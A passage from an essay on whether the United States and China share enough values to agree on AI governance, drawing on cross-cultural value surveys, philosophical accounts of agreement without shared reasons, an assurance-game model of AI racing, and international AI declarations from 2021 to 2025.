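People may also mean different things by the same value. Schwartz's security value includes family security, national security and social order, so if two people rate it equally highly, one may be thinking of locking the door and the other of banning demonstrations. The data are also old. The Shanghai workers answered in 1990, before most of China's economic growth. In addition, none of the 13 broad samples was American.

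### Seven rules of cooperation

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) used anthropologists' descriptions of whole societies to test the theory that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. Game theorists call these problems non-zero-sum because the players can all gain or all lose together. Relatives can raise more children by helping one another, and people who trade favours both end up better off. Rivals can avoid a fight that would hurt them both if the stronger shows courage and the weaker gives way. The researchers derived seven rules from such cases: help your family, help your group, return favours, be brave, defer to superiors, divide disputed resources fairly, and respect other people's property.

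They then collected passages about ethics in 60 societies from more than 600 sources, according to the World Economic Forum (2019). Coders recorded whether each passage mentioned one of the seven behaviours, and whether the society considered it good or bad. The societies considered the behaviour good in 961 of 962 cases. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where people admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of anyone. Whitehouse, quoted in *Universals of Morality (without God)* (Godfrey, 2024), explains that bravery took precedence there over respect for property.

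That explanation is reasonable, but it also means that agreement on the seven rules settles little. If two societies accept all seven but rank them differently, one can honour a thief whom the other would punish. Curry told the World Economic Forum that everyone shares "a common moral code", which is true of the rules people endorse but not of how they rank them.

The figure of 961 out of 962 counts only the cases in which an anthropologist mentioned one of the behaviours, so it also doesn't show that every society has every rule. Where nobody mentioned fair division, the rule may have been missing or the anthropologist may have been interested in something else. The researchers also looked only for rules about cooperation, so they could not find out how much societies disagree about sex, food or the gods.

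In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the search to 256 societies. They used a computer to count words associated with each of the seven rules and checked the results against the earlier hand-coding. They found most of the rules in most societies and in every region, with small differences between regions and between ways of making a living. The wider coverage makes it less likely that the first 60 societies were unusual. But counting words is cruder than hand-coding, since a passage with many words about property may describe people who respect it or people who don't. Both studies also depend on what outsiders chose to write down.

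The main objection to applying these rules to relations between states is that most of them operate within a group. A band of warriors can burn down the next village without breaking any of the seven rules, as long as they share their food fairly, obey their chief and fight bravely. Engineers in California and Hangzhou could likewise work late to help their own sides win a race that endangers both, and their loyalty and courage may even make the race harder to stop.

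Returning favours is the most promising of the seven rules because it doesn't require the parties to like each other or belong to the same group. If one government warns another about a dangerous AI system, both have reason to expect the second to return the favour. People also have some concern for outsiders. In Bai and colleagues' eight-country study, nearly everyone thought harm to foreigners was as bad as harm to compatriots.

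### Freedom or security

In the latest round of the World Values Survey, 93% of Chinese respondents and 28% of Americans said security was more important than freedom, according to *What the West Gets Wrong About China* (Mitter and Johnson, 2021). This is one of the largest differences between the two publics on any question about values.

Respondents' caution and differences in language may explain part of the 65-point gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. Security is the politically safe answer in China, where the government justifies many of its restrictions in the name of stability. Chinese also uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so a respondent in Chengdu may think of safe streets and safe food, while an American may think of airport searches and wiretaps.

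Lundgren and Tallberg found a clearer preference for AI safety rules among Americans than among Chinese respondents, so a public that puts security first may not be more cautious about new technology. People who want public order can still welcome powerful AI, especially if they expect it to help keep order. Negotiators therefore can't assume that appeals to "security" will win Chinese support for slowing AI down.

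The survey also asks people to choose between freedom and equality, but doesn't specify what kind of equality. In 2011, Pew Research Center asked a more concrete question, whether it was more important that everyone be free to pursue their goals without interference from the state or that the state guarantee that nobody is in need. Americans chose freedom by 58% to 35%, while majorities in Britain (55%), Germany (62%), France (64%) and Spain (67%) chose the guarantee. The question is 15 years old and is more about whether everyone has enough than about equality, but the results show that countries with the same kind of government can rank freedom quite differently.

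People also care about the value they rank second. Americans who choose freedom over security still fund a very large military through their taxes, and Chinese respondents who choose security may resent censors deleting their posts.

### Prosperity and independence

Prosperity seems to be a shared value, even though wealth ranks low in Schwartz's survey, where it counts as part of power. A person may not care about being rich but still want her country's economy to grow, because growth pays for her parents' hospital and her children's school. When Nira Data asked people what democracy is for, the most common answer in most countries was raising living standards. Few governments, democratic or not, expect to last long if incomes fall.

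A government may want its country to be rich or to be richer than a rival, and an agreement on AI affects these goals differently. Suppose a safety rule lowers annual growth in both China and the United States from 4% to 3%. A government that cares about living standards would want something in return, while one that cares only about its lead would have lost nothing, because neither country would gain on the other. If the rule bound only one country, its government would have reason to object on either ground. Governments usually care about both goals, and their officials seldom say how much each matters to them. When they oppose a halt, it would help to know which loss they fear, since compensation could make up for slower growth but only equal restraint by the rival could protect a lead.

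States value independence at least as much. The Chinese government's 2011 white paper, *China's Peaceful Development*, lists sovereignty and territorial integrity among the country's "core interests", along with the conditions for continued economic development. The US National Security Strategy of 2025 also argues that every nation should put its own interests first and guard its sovereignty. The public in both countries values independence too. In the latest round of the World Values Survey, about 89% of Chinese respondents and 60% of Americans said they would be willing to fight for their country in a war. Only 13% said so in Japan, which may reflect memories of the Second World War more than indifference to independence.

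Two states can clash because they hold the same value. The philosopher Immanuel Kant retold a joke about the French king Francis I, who claimed to be in perfect harmony with the emperor Charles V because they both wanted the same thing, the city of Milan. Similarly, if two states each want final authority over a disputed island, their aims conflict even though they both value sovereignty. Preventing extinction is different, because one country can't avoid it at another's expense.

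States can also protect their sovereignty by respecting each other's borders and laws, as most have promised to do in treaties. This kind of sovereignty gives governments a reason to refuse foreign inspectors in their data centres. It also gives them a reason to keep AI systems under control, since a government that cannot stop a machine on its own territory is no longer fully sovereign there. Rules that each state enforces on its own companies fit both reasons better than rules that an international body enforces on states.

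### Whom should a driverless car save?

The evidence so far concerns general values, but *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), by Edmond Awad and colleagues, tested how people apply them in hard cases. In an online game, a driverless car's brakes had failed, and players chose whether to let it kill the group ahead or send it towards another group. The game varied the groups, including whether they were humans or pets, how many there were, and their age, sex, fitness, social status and respect for traffic signals. Players from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions.

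Players most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. When the choice involved age, they were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. The 130 countries with at least 100 players fell into three broad clusters.

| Cluster | Examples | How it differed |
|---|---|---|
| Western | United States, Britain, Germany | Usually close to the overall pattern |
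| Eastern | China, Japan, Indonesia, Pakistan | Weaker preference for the young over the old |
| Southern | Much of Latin America, France | Weaker preference for humans over pets, stronger preference for women |

These clusters don't separate democracies from autocracies. Japan was in the same cluster as China, while France and Germany were in different ones. Institutions did seem to matter in other ways. Players from countries with weak legal systems were more forgiving of jaywalkers, and those from more unequal countries gave more weight to social status.

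The players were volunteers who had come across a website, and young, educated men were heavily overrepresented. Collecting 40 million decisions doesn't correct this bias. Elderly farmers in Henan, for example, might have had firm opinions about whether to spare the old, but they were very unlikely to be included.

The method may have distorted the results even more. Players had to choose a victim and could not ask the car to ignore age or status. In a 2020 reply, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray added the option of treating people equally, and most respondents chose it for characteristics such as age, sex and status. Regions differed in how much players favoured the young, but many of those players may have preferred that the car ignore age altogether.

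The philosopher Abby Everett Jaques also objected in 2019 that the game presents each crash as a single event, while someone who programs a car sets a policy for millions of journeys. A player may spare a child over a pensioner once without wanting every car in the country to treat pensioners as worth less. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already ruled out any distinction by age, sex or physical condition in unavoidable accidents in 2017.

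The preferences for sparing humans and for sparing more people are more convincing, because they are strong in all three clusters and don't require anyone to rank people by worth. They would support a rule that AI systems must not sacrifice human lives for property or convenience. They don't show that people consider extinction uniquely bad, since a player who spares five people instead of one is counting victims, as most participants did in Schubert and colleagues' experiments. The shared preference for saving more lives also has limits. In a later study of 70,000 people in 42 countries, Awad and colleagues found that people everywhere were more willing to divert a trolley towards one person to save five than to push someone in front of it. East Asian respondents were generally less willing to sacrifice one person in either case.

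### Have values grown closer?

*Is modernization widening cultural differences?* (Talhelm, 2026) describes a large analysis of the World Values Survey, which found that countries' values grew further apart between 1981 and 2022. The analysis covered 76 countries and 40 questions asked in every round of the survey over that period. For each question, the researchers measured how far apart the countries' averages were, and across all 40 this spread grew by 28%. This suggests that states that disagree now cannot count on modern life to close the gap.

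Countries moved apart on 27 of the questions, most of all on those about personal freedom and tolerance. The spread in countries' answers grew by 141% on whether homosexuality can be justified and by 42% on whether children should learn obedience. Between the early rounds and the latest, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. Rich Western countries generally became more permissive, while opinion in Asia and Africa changed much less.

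The divergence also appears among the 33 countries that took part in the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, so it does not come only from different countries taking part in different rounds. Values in these 33 countries were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s but had not clearly moved any further apart by the 2010s, so divergence may have slowed or stopped.

Kaasa and Minkov (2020), in *Are the World's National Cultures Becoming More Similar?*, compared the same 18 countries in the late 1990s and the early 2010s and found more mixed results. Opinions on abortion, divorce and homosexuality diverged, as in the larger analysis, even though acceptance was rising. Countries differed about as much as before in how important people considered family, work, religion and leisure. But they became more alike in what parents want for their children, as many moved from valuing obedience and religion towards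 valuing independence and responsibility. The two studies' results on obedience differ, probably because they cover different countries and years, and this suggests that results for single questions are fragile.

Talhelm's explanation for divergence is that as societies modernize, people use new wealth to live out values they already had. Hong Kong and Canada both grew much richer after 2000, but the share of people who wanted children to learn responsibility rose from 19% to 52% in Hong Kong and fell slightly in Canada. He also finds a growing difference within China. Provinces that historically grew rice, which required neighbours to share water and labour, have more three-generation households and fewer people living alone than wheat-growing provinces. The correlation between rice and such signs of collectivism rose from 0.18 in 1982 to 0.38 in 2020. With only about 30 provinces, a rise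 of that size could well be due to chance. The theory is also hard to test until researchers can identify those existing values in advance.

None of the 40 questions concerned human extinction, and two governments can agree on how to test an AI model even if their citizens disagree about divorce. The divergence casts more doubt on the hope that China will come to accept liberal democracy as it grows richer, because the values that diverged most are the ones closest to individual liberty.

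Some evidence suggests that working together brings countries' values closer. Neighbouring countries became more alike even as the world's regions drew apart. *United in diversity?* compared European countries between 1992 and 2011 and found that the longer a country had belonged to the European Union, the closer its values were to those of the founding members. Countries that were already similar may have joined earlier, which would explain part of the pattern. But if membership itself contributed, states don't need to wait for shared values before adopting common rules, because living under the rules may produce some of the agreement.

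## Agreeing on rules without agreeing on reasons

People in different cultures agree about some values and disagree about many others. Their disagreement is not enough to show that no moral view is better than any other, which is one form of *relativism*. People also used to disagree about what caused malaria, which some blamed on bad air and others on evil spirits. The cause was a parasite, and the disagreement didn't make the theories equally good. Anyone who infers relativism from disagreement about elections or inheritance needs a further reason to think that morality is different from medicine.

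The philosopher John Mackie offered such a reason in 1977. He thought that moral beliefs mostly follow from how people already live. People approve of monogamy because they grew up in monogamous societies, and hardly anyone adopts it after discovering that it is right. If customs explain moral beliefs this well, Mackie argued, we don't need to suppose that people perceive moral facts. His argument is weaker the more disagreement has other causes. Two people who disagree about halting AI development may expect different consequences, and slave owners who defended slavery had money at stake. Surveys rarely separate these causes, so we can't use them to judge whether Mackie was right.

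Relativism doesn't support tolerance, though many people accept it because it seems to. If no moral view is better than another, the view that we should respect other cultures is no better than the view that we should conquer them. The English philosopher Bernard Williams made much the same point in 1972.

Agreement doesn't prove that people are right. Nearly every large ancient society accepted slavery. Most American and Chinese participants in Coleman and colleagues' studies thought extinction too unlikely to be governments' top priority, and both groups could be wrong. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, points out that nobody can work out what AI systems ought to do just by studying what people believe, because people make mistakes. He adds that broad support within a society doesn't make an oppressive practice acceptable.

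Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, still thinks agreement matters. Even someone who had found the true moral theory could not prove it to everyone else, so building powerful AI on it would mean imposing it on people who reject it. He therefore looks for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair. Negotiators have a more practical reason to want agreement, because no court or police force can make China or the United States follow a rule it rejects.

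### Four ways to agree on an off switch

Suppose China and the United States agree to ban AI systems that humans cannot shut down. Their agreement could take any of four forms, which differ in how deeply each side accepts the rule.

In a *modus vivendi*, each state keeps the ban only while the balance of power and interest favours doing so. Neither government thinks it could win a race to build such systems, so both hold back, but either would resume if it gained a large enough lead in chips. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against ballistic missiles, partly because each feared an expensive contest that neither could win. The United States withdrew in 2002, when Russia was much weaker, citing the threat from smaller hostile states. The treaty lasted 30 years, so a modus vivendi can be worth having.

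In a *compromise*, each side gives way on what matters less to it. Imagine that the United States cares most about including military systems in the ban, while China cares most about keeping foreign inspectors out of its data centres. They could agree on a ban that covers military systems and lets each country inspect its own. A compromise is defined by how the states settle the terms, whatever their reasons for keeping them. If they keep the terms only while doing so serves their interests, the compromise is also a modus vivendi. Even then, it will probably last longer than terms that one side accepted under pressure, because both sides would lose something they care about if it collapsed.

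An *incompletely theorized agreement* is agreement on a particular rule or outcome without agreement on the theory behind it. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term in the 1990s, after noticing that judges often reach the same verdict while disagreeing about what law is for. American officials might want a ban on AI systems that can't be shut down because they fear extinction, and Chinese officials because they fear a machine that ignores the Communist Party. An engineer in either country may simply consider an off switch good engineering. The treaty would specify how fast a system must shut down and who tests it, without stating the purpose. Sunstein thought such agreements also help people respect one another, since nobody has to admit their deepest convictions are wrong.

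The American philosopher John Rawls used the term *overlapping consensus* for an agreement in which each party supports the same principles for its own moral reasons. A Confucian might support a ban on uncontrollable AI because such AI could end the constant generation of life, and a Christian because building it would show pride. A liberal might argue that people must be able to dismiss whatever governs them. A state can join an incompletely theorized agreement for selfish reasons, or without having thought about its reasons. In an overlapping consensus, each state has a moral reason to keep the ban even when it would gain from breaking it.

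People's reasons for keeping an agreement can change. Cohen, a political philosopher, describes in *Minimalism About Human Rights* how the Catholic Church changed its mind about religious freedom. Its older doctrine held that "error has no rights", and Catholics tolerated other religions only where they were too weak to do anything else. At the Second Vatican Council in the 1960s, the Church grounded toleration in human dignity, which it now said required freedom from coercion. Cohen sees this as a sincere reinterpretation of Catholic teaching rather than a surrender to modern politics. A sceptic could reply that the Church had lived with toleration for so long that it needed a justification. Even the sceptical account is encouraging for treaties, because it means that rules people first accept out of weakness can later gain moral support.

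### Decent societies

China is not a liberal democracy, so Americans may wonder whether they can have anything deeper than a modus vivendi with its government. Rawls considered the general question in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He argued that liberal societies should treat some non-liberal societies as equals instead of merely putting up with them. He called these societies "decent", and imagined a Muslim example, Kazanistan, where only Muslims can hold high office. A decent society meets four conditions:

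- It has no aggressive aims abroad.
- It secures basic human rights, including life, freedom from slavery and some freedom of conscience.
- Its officials sincerely believe that the law serves the common good, so citizens can regard obeying it as a real duty.
- It consults every group, allows dissent and answers objections seriously.

Such a society can have human rights without liberal individualism. In a passage Cohen quotes, Rawls writes that people there have rights as members of groups and need those rights to carry out their duties.

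Rawls then imagined representatives of liberal peoples choosing international rules without knowing how large or powerful their own country was. He expected them to choose rules such as keeping treaties, fighting only in self-defence and respecting human rights, and he expected representatives of decent peoples to choose the same ones. This thought experiment is useful for governing AI because much of the resistance to common rules comes from states that know they are ahead. A government that didn't know whether it would lead or lag would be much less likely to oppose a ban on systems nobody can shut down.

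Rawls's critics object that he puts the interests of peoples above those of the individuals within them. The philosopher Kok-Chor Tan argues that liberals don't let a group in their own society treat its members as unequal, so they have no good reason to accept this from a foreign state. A woman in a decent society may have no equal say in its laws, and her country's representative may well be one of the men who benefit from this inequality. Rawls answered that societies reform better from within and that foreign pressure breeds resentment. That is often true, and it is a reason to be patient with a society, but it doesn't show that the society treats its members justly.

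Rawls's theory is also of limited use for China, because many liberals would deny that China is decent in his sense. The government collects opinions on draft laws, but it deletes the posts of critics such as Lao Dongyan instead of answering them. If China fails Rawls's conditions, liberal states can have only a modus vivendi with it under his theory. That seems too pessimistic for a narrow rule about off switches, because a government can mistreat its critics and still sincerely believe that machines should not rule people.

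### An unforced consensus

In *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights* (1996), the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor asks how societies with very different beliefs could agree on human rights without any of them imposing its view. He writes that they would "agree on the norms, while disagreeing on why they were the right norms". He credits the idea to the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain. Maritain was certain that his own justification of human rights was the only sound one, but he was happy to agree in practice with people equally certain of an opposing justification.

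Taylor separates the legal form of Western human rights, in which individuals hold rights, from a philosophy in which individuals come before society and must consent to its rules. In the legal form, my right to life means more than that killing me is wrong. The right belongs to me, so I can help to enforce it and in principle waive it. Critics often attack the legal form and the philosophy together, as Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, did when he worried that American law breaks up communities. Taylor thinks a country could adopt either one without the other, though he suspects that both would have to change somewhat.

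Taylor gives Buddhism as an example. Carnegie Council's *A Proposal for an "Unforced Consensus"* (1996), a report on the workshop where he presented the paper, explains that Buddhist reverence for life and Western humanism both protect people, although they are based on very different views of the world. Equality between men and women is harder to agree on because many traditions don't readily accommodate it. Taylor advised campaigners not to present it as a radical break with the past, since this could provoke a fundamentalist reaction.

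At the same workshop, the political scientist Donald Emmerson pointed out that Taylor's proposal assumes liberal democracy. People can reach an unforced consensus only if they are free to argue, and authoritarian governments limit argument. This is a serious problem for Taylor because he wanted whole societies to find their own reasons. If the Chinese government signed a ban on uncontrollable AI, its agreement could be unforced in the sense that no foreign power had compelled it. But Chinese citizens would have had little chance to say whether they shared the government's reasons or had any reasons of their own to support the ban.

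Norms and reasons are also harder to separate than Taylor suggests, because people use the reasons to interpret the norms. Suppose a treaty bans AI systems that humans can't shut down, and a government builds one that only its president can shut down. The system may comply if the ban is meant to prevent extinction, since a human can stop it, but it defeats the ban's purpose if the ban is meant to let people govern themselves. The parties could avoid this dispute by specifying in the treaty who must be able to shut a system down, but they can't foresee every case.

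*An Overlapping Consensus* (2004), an essay in the *Review of Politics*, concludes that Taylor only partly answers the criticisms of Rawls. It credits Taylor with distinguishing a tradition from a *comprehensive doctrine*, Rawls's term for a worked-out view of what matters in life. People within a tradition argue about what it requires, so it can come to support a rule it once opposed, as Catholicism did with toleration. Cohen would therefore work out reasonable principles first and leave each tradition to find its own support for them, rather than define shared principles as whatever all traditions already have in common. Confucian classics contain no concept of human rights, for example, but they assign people duties to parents, children and rulers. A Confucian can argue that people who are enslaved, starving or afraid of arbitrary arrest cannot carry out those duties, and so have a claim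 to protection.

### From human rights to AI

Gabriel considers human rights a promising basis for a worldwide overlapping consensus on AI, because African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thinkers have all found reasons to support them. But he thinks the widely supported *negative* rights, which forbid people to do certain things to one another, give little guidance about what AI should be for. *Positive* rights, such as a right to healthcare, would give more guidance, but fewer governments accept them.

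He also thinks it is too early to claim a consensus on AI ethics. Companies and rich countries have written most of the published principles. People who agree that AI should be "fair" may disagree about whether fairness covers only how a system makes decisions or also who gains from it. A real consensus would have to include more cultures, give concrete guidance, and keep its support after people had seen the principles in practice.

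One response to the trade-off is to give up the positive rights. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) proposes that all civilian AI systems should respect a short list of negative rights, such as the rights to life and property and the right not to be tortured. These would limit what a system may do while it pursues its owner's goals. Because phrases such as "security of the person" are vague, a court would decide what they mean. An action would respect human rights if the court would judge that it did. Developers would train AI systems to predict the court's decisions and reject any plan that would probably break the rules.

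Bajgar and Horenovsky reject the objection that such a list is too short to be useful, arguing that practically every country already protects life, physical safety and property through its courts. They also expect authoritarian governments to agree, because nobody wants dangerous machines violating rights in the streets without orders. This is plausible for harm that no official ordered, but much less so for censorship and tracking, which some governments want AI to carry out. The proposal also shifts the dispute from values to who appoints the judges. China and the United States might accept the same list of rights but each refuse to let the other's judges interpret it.

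Some disagreements between countries turn out to be misunderstandings. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) draws on a workshop with scholars from Britain, China and Japan. It argues that people often overestimate how far "Eastern" and "Western" values conflict. In 2019, for instance, the Chinese authorities banned 100 apps for failing to meet data privacy standards, though Westerners often suppose that China cares little about privacy. Many also thought China's social credit system gave every citizen a single score, when it was a collection of separate schemes. These examples show that foreigners misread China, but the remaining disagreements may still be large, because a government can protect its citizens' data from companies and still insist on access to it.

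Where real disagreements remain, ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues recommend looking for an overlapping consensus on practical rules. Wong, who also writes on the ethics of information, fears that rules acceptable to every philosophy will be too thin to have any moral content. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues answer that a rule becomes more robust when several philosophies support it.

Whether different reasons make a rule last longer depends on who holds them. Suppose a ban between two states collapses if either has no reason left to keep it, and each reason has a 90% chance of surviving for 20 years. If both states rely on the same reason, the ban has a 90% chance of lasting that long. If each relies on a different reason, and these survive or fail independently, the chance falls to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If each state has two independent reasons of its own, it has a 99% chance of keeping at least one,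 and the ban has about a 98% chance of lasting. Differences between countries help more of them to sign, but a rule lasts longer when each country has several reasons for it. Negotiators would do well to find arguments that appeal to soldiers, engineers and religious believers in both countries.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, apply Sunstein's idea of incompletely theorized agreement to a dispute among AI policy researchers. Some worry most about existing harms, such as biased algorithms, and others about future systems that could threaten humanity. Stix and Maas argue that both groups can support the same policies on military AI or disinformation without settling which danger is greater. They recommend such agreements when people need a decision urgently and are unlikely to resolve their underlying disagreement soon. Much of AI diplomacy meets both conditions.

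They also identify three weaknesses. The agreement can be brittle because nobody has worked out its limits. It is also a stopgap, and people who settle for it too early may miss a better policy that further argument would have revealed. And if the parties draft it badly, they may agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which is too vague to act on. If a country came to depend on an AI system to run its electricity grid, officials could switch the system off, but hospitals would lose power. Two governments that had never discussed the purpose of the ban on AI systems that humans cannot shut down could easily disagree about whether it covers this one.

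States also have to worry about cheating, which researchers mostly don't. A state that secretly breaks a ban could gain a decisive lead before anybody notices. If one group of researchers stops supporting a joint proposal, the other group can see this and loses little.

### Thin rules and vague ones

John P. Nelson, who studies public policy at Oregon State University, thinks the search for universal principles has produced very little. His example in *What Do We Want From AI?* (Nelson, 2026) is a one-sentence statement, signed by prominent scientists and company heads, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. "Who could disagree with that?" he asks, and he doubts that the statement reduces any risk. He would start from *public values*, the goals that almost everyone in a political community endorses. In a survey of more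 than 2,000 Americans by his co-author Barry Bozeman, over 90% supported freedom of speech, gender equality and physical safety, among other values. Nelson wants citizens to discuss what such values require of AI, and American states to try out different laws.

His criticism fits the sentence, which doesn't say who should do what. But a rule can be thin without being vague. A ban on systems that fail a specified shutdown test covers very little of what people care about, but an inspector could check whether a company had complied. The sentence about extinction covers the survival of humanity, but it sets no requirement that anyone could break. The signatories agreed on a general aim and left the particulars open, which is the reverse of Sunstein's approach.

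Nelson's alternative also depends on institutions that don't exist between countries. He accepts that Americans disagree bitterly about what free speech requires, but they have legislatures, elections and courts to settle the matter for a time. China and the United States share no such institutions. Public deliberation within each country could still help with a treaty by showing negotiators which rules their citizens would support and why. In China, it would face the difficulty Emmerson raised about Taylor's proposal.

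### Two states that both want to survive

Even a precise rule that both sides endorse may fail. Suppose two states must each decide whether to race to build a dangerous AI system or stop. A state gains 10 by racing, but each state would lose 100 in a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe is 20% if both race, 15% if only one does, and zero if neither does. The table shows what each choice is worth to a state on average.

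| | The other state races | The other state stops |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 10 − 20 = −10 | 10 − 15 = −5 |
| Stop | 0 − 15 = −15 | 0 |

A state does better by racing if it expects the other to race (−10 against −15), because its own restraint would lower the risk by only five points, but it does better by stopping if it expects the other to stop (0 against −5). Both states prefer a world in which nobody races, yet both will race if each expects the other to. With these numbers, racing is the better choice whenever a state thinks the other is more likely than not to race. Game theorists call this an *assurance game* because each player lacks assurance about what the other will do.

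The two states may have different reasons for counting the catastrophe as a loss of 100. One may fear human extinction and the other losing its authority to a machine. As long as each considers the catastrophe that bad, they face the same choices and could keep the same ban.

Differences in belief are more damaging. Suppose one state believes that all the risks are a tenth as high, 2% if both states race and 1.5% if only one does. By its estimate, racing is worth 8 if the other state races and 8.5 if the other stops, while stopping is worth −1.5 if the other races and 0 if both stop. It therefore races whatever the other state does, even though it considers a catastrophe just as bad. The more worried state can predict this, so it races too.

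The worried state could offer to pay the optimistic state to accept a ban. The worried state expects to lose 10 in a race, and the optimistic state expects to gain 8, so a payment of 9 would leave both better off by their own estimates. But the optimistic state would gain another 8.5 by taking the money and racing in secret, so the deal would need reliable inspections. Payments would also reward governments for pretending to be less worried than they are.

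The reasons behind an agreement matter when circumstances change. If the gain from racing rose from 10 to 16, a state that believed the original risks would race even if it were sure the other would stop, because racing would be worth 16 − 15 = 1. A modus vivendi would then collapse. If the state also believed that building a machine nobody can control is wrong, and counted this as a loss of 5, racing would be worth −4 and it would still stop. Moral reasons make a ban more durable, though a large enough gain could outweigh them too.

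Governments can help build both shared beliefs and trust. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues, who regard mistrust as one of the biggest barriers to cooperation on AI, point out that a community of arms-control experts gave American and Soviet officials a shared understanding of the nuclear danger. Joint research on AI could do the same, but it would be harder because people still dispute whether AI could permanently escape human control, while both superpowers knew that nuclear weapons could destroy cities. Inspections can supply some of the trust by letting governments check what their rivals are doing.

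Two governments can thus agree completely that humanity must survive and still build the systems most likely to endanger it. In this example, they will keep a ban only if both believe that racing alone carries a risk above 10% and each is confident enough that the other will stop.

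## What governments have agreed to in writing

Governments' declarations, resolutions and joint statements are a second kind of evidence about shared values. In one way they are better evidence than surveys, because they come from the governments that would have to keep an agreement. Diplomats may argue for days over a single word, and what they insist on or strike out shows some of their priorities.

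A signature shows much less. Most of these texts aren't legally binding, so a government gives up almost nothing by signing, while refusing can look bad. Suppose 95% of governments that care about a value would sign a declaration in its favour, and so would 80% of those that don't. If we start with a 50% chance that a government cares, its signature should raise our estimate only to 54%, while a refusal would lower it to 20%. Vague wording weakens the evidence further, because each government can read its own policy into the text. The government that signed may also be out of office within a few years.

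### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

The best-known precedent is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in December 1948. In 1947, while officials were drafting it, UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, sent well over a hundred thinkers a questionnaire about human rights. About 60 replied. Gandhi wrote that he had learned from his mother that rights come from doing one's duty. The Chinese philosopher Lo Chung-shu explained that Chinese thinkers had seldom discussed rights because they framed ethics as duties to others. He still thought the idea fitted Chinese tradition, and proposed three basic rights: to live, to express oneself and to enjoy life.

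Jacques Maritain, whose view of human rights Taylor later took up, liked to tell a story about a UNESCO meeting in this period, where someone was astonished that supporters of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. The supporters replied, "We agree about the rights but on condition that no one asks us why."

The inquiry is weaker evidence of worldwide agreement than the story suggests. The anthropologist Mark Goodale found in the archives that most of the respondents came from Europe and North America, and that the UN commission drafting the declaration made little use of their answers. The drafters had to find their own way to avoid the question of reasons. P. C. Chang, who represented China's Nationalist government, argued for leaving God and nature out of the first article. He said believers could still find God in the statement that all people are born free and equal,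 and others could accept it on their own terms. The result was an incompletely theorized agreement, a term Sunstein coined decades later.

Forty-eight countries voted for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, none voted against it, and eight abstained. South Africa was building apartheid, which plainly violated the declaration. Saudi Arabia objected to the right to change one's religion and to equal rights in marriage. The Soviet Union and five other communist states complained that the text did too little against fascism and interfered with national sovereignty. Religion didn't determine how countries voted. Pakistan, also a Muslim-majority country, voted in favour, and its foreign minister, Zafrulla Khan, quoted the Quran in defence of the right to change one's religion.

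Most of Africa and much of Asia were still under colonial rule in 1948 and had no vote on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. This weakens the declaration's claim to be universal, though less so since 1993, when 171 states, including China and the United States, reaffirmed it in Vienna. Governments' treaty commitments are more revealing than their endorsements, because treaties are binding. In 1966 the UN turned the declaration into two treaties, one on civil and political rights and one on economic, social and cultural rights. The United States ratified the first in 1992 and has never ratified the second. China ratified the second in 2001, and has signed the first but not ratified it. Both governments endorse all the rights in the declaration, but each has ratified only the treaty closer to how it already governs.

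Even a non-binding agreement can also cause trouble later for a government that signs it. In 1975 the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act, a non-binding agreement with Western countries, mainly because the text accepted Europe's post-war borders. The text also included a promise to respect human rights. Within a year, dissidents in Moscow had formed a group to record breaches of that promise, and Western governments raised these breaches with Soviet leaders for the next decade. A government that signs a vague text on AI likewise gives its critics something to quote, though this works better where critics can publish.

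### AI declarations from 2021 to 2025

UNESCO's 193 members adopted the first worldwide text on AI, the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, in November 2021. It is unusually specific in places, stating for example that governments should not use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. China accepted this, although it watches its citizens with one of the world's largest camera networks. The United States had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and so had no part in the decision. It rejoined in 2023, but the Trump administration announced in 2025 that it would leave again.

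Britain held the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023, at Bletchley Park. China and the United States both joined the resulting statement, along with 26 other countries and the European Union, and New Zealand followed a year later. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) says that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. It also mentions the difficulty of controlling systems that behave in ways people don't intend. It acknowledges extreme risk more clearly than any other text here that China and the United States have both accepted, but it does not mention extinction, and an official could take "catastrophic" to mean something like a long power cut.

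The signatories promised little. They agreed to study the risks together and to develop policies in their own countries "as appropriate", and used the word "appropriate" nine times in about three pages. They twice allowed for differences in "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". When ministers met again in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on common thresholds for severe risks, such as a model's ability to escape human oversight. The United States signed this more specific text, but China, which had accepted the earlier general warning, did not.

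The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI that year, both without a vote. In March, the United States proposed the first, which deals with making AI safe and using it for development. In July, China proposed the second, which deals with helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity. Each government supported the other's resolution, and both leave out military uses.

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused for almost opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a promising industry. A British government spokesman said the statement dealt too little with national security and was too unclear about how global governance would work. Britain's refusal therefore didn't show indifference to danger. This is a reason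 to be careful with the 20% in the calculation above, since a government can refuse to sign because it wants a stronger text.

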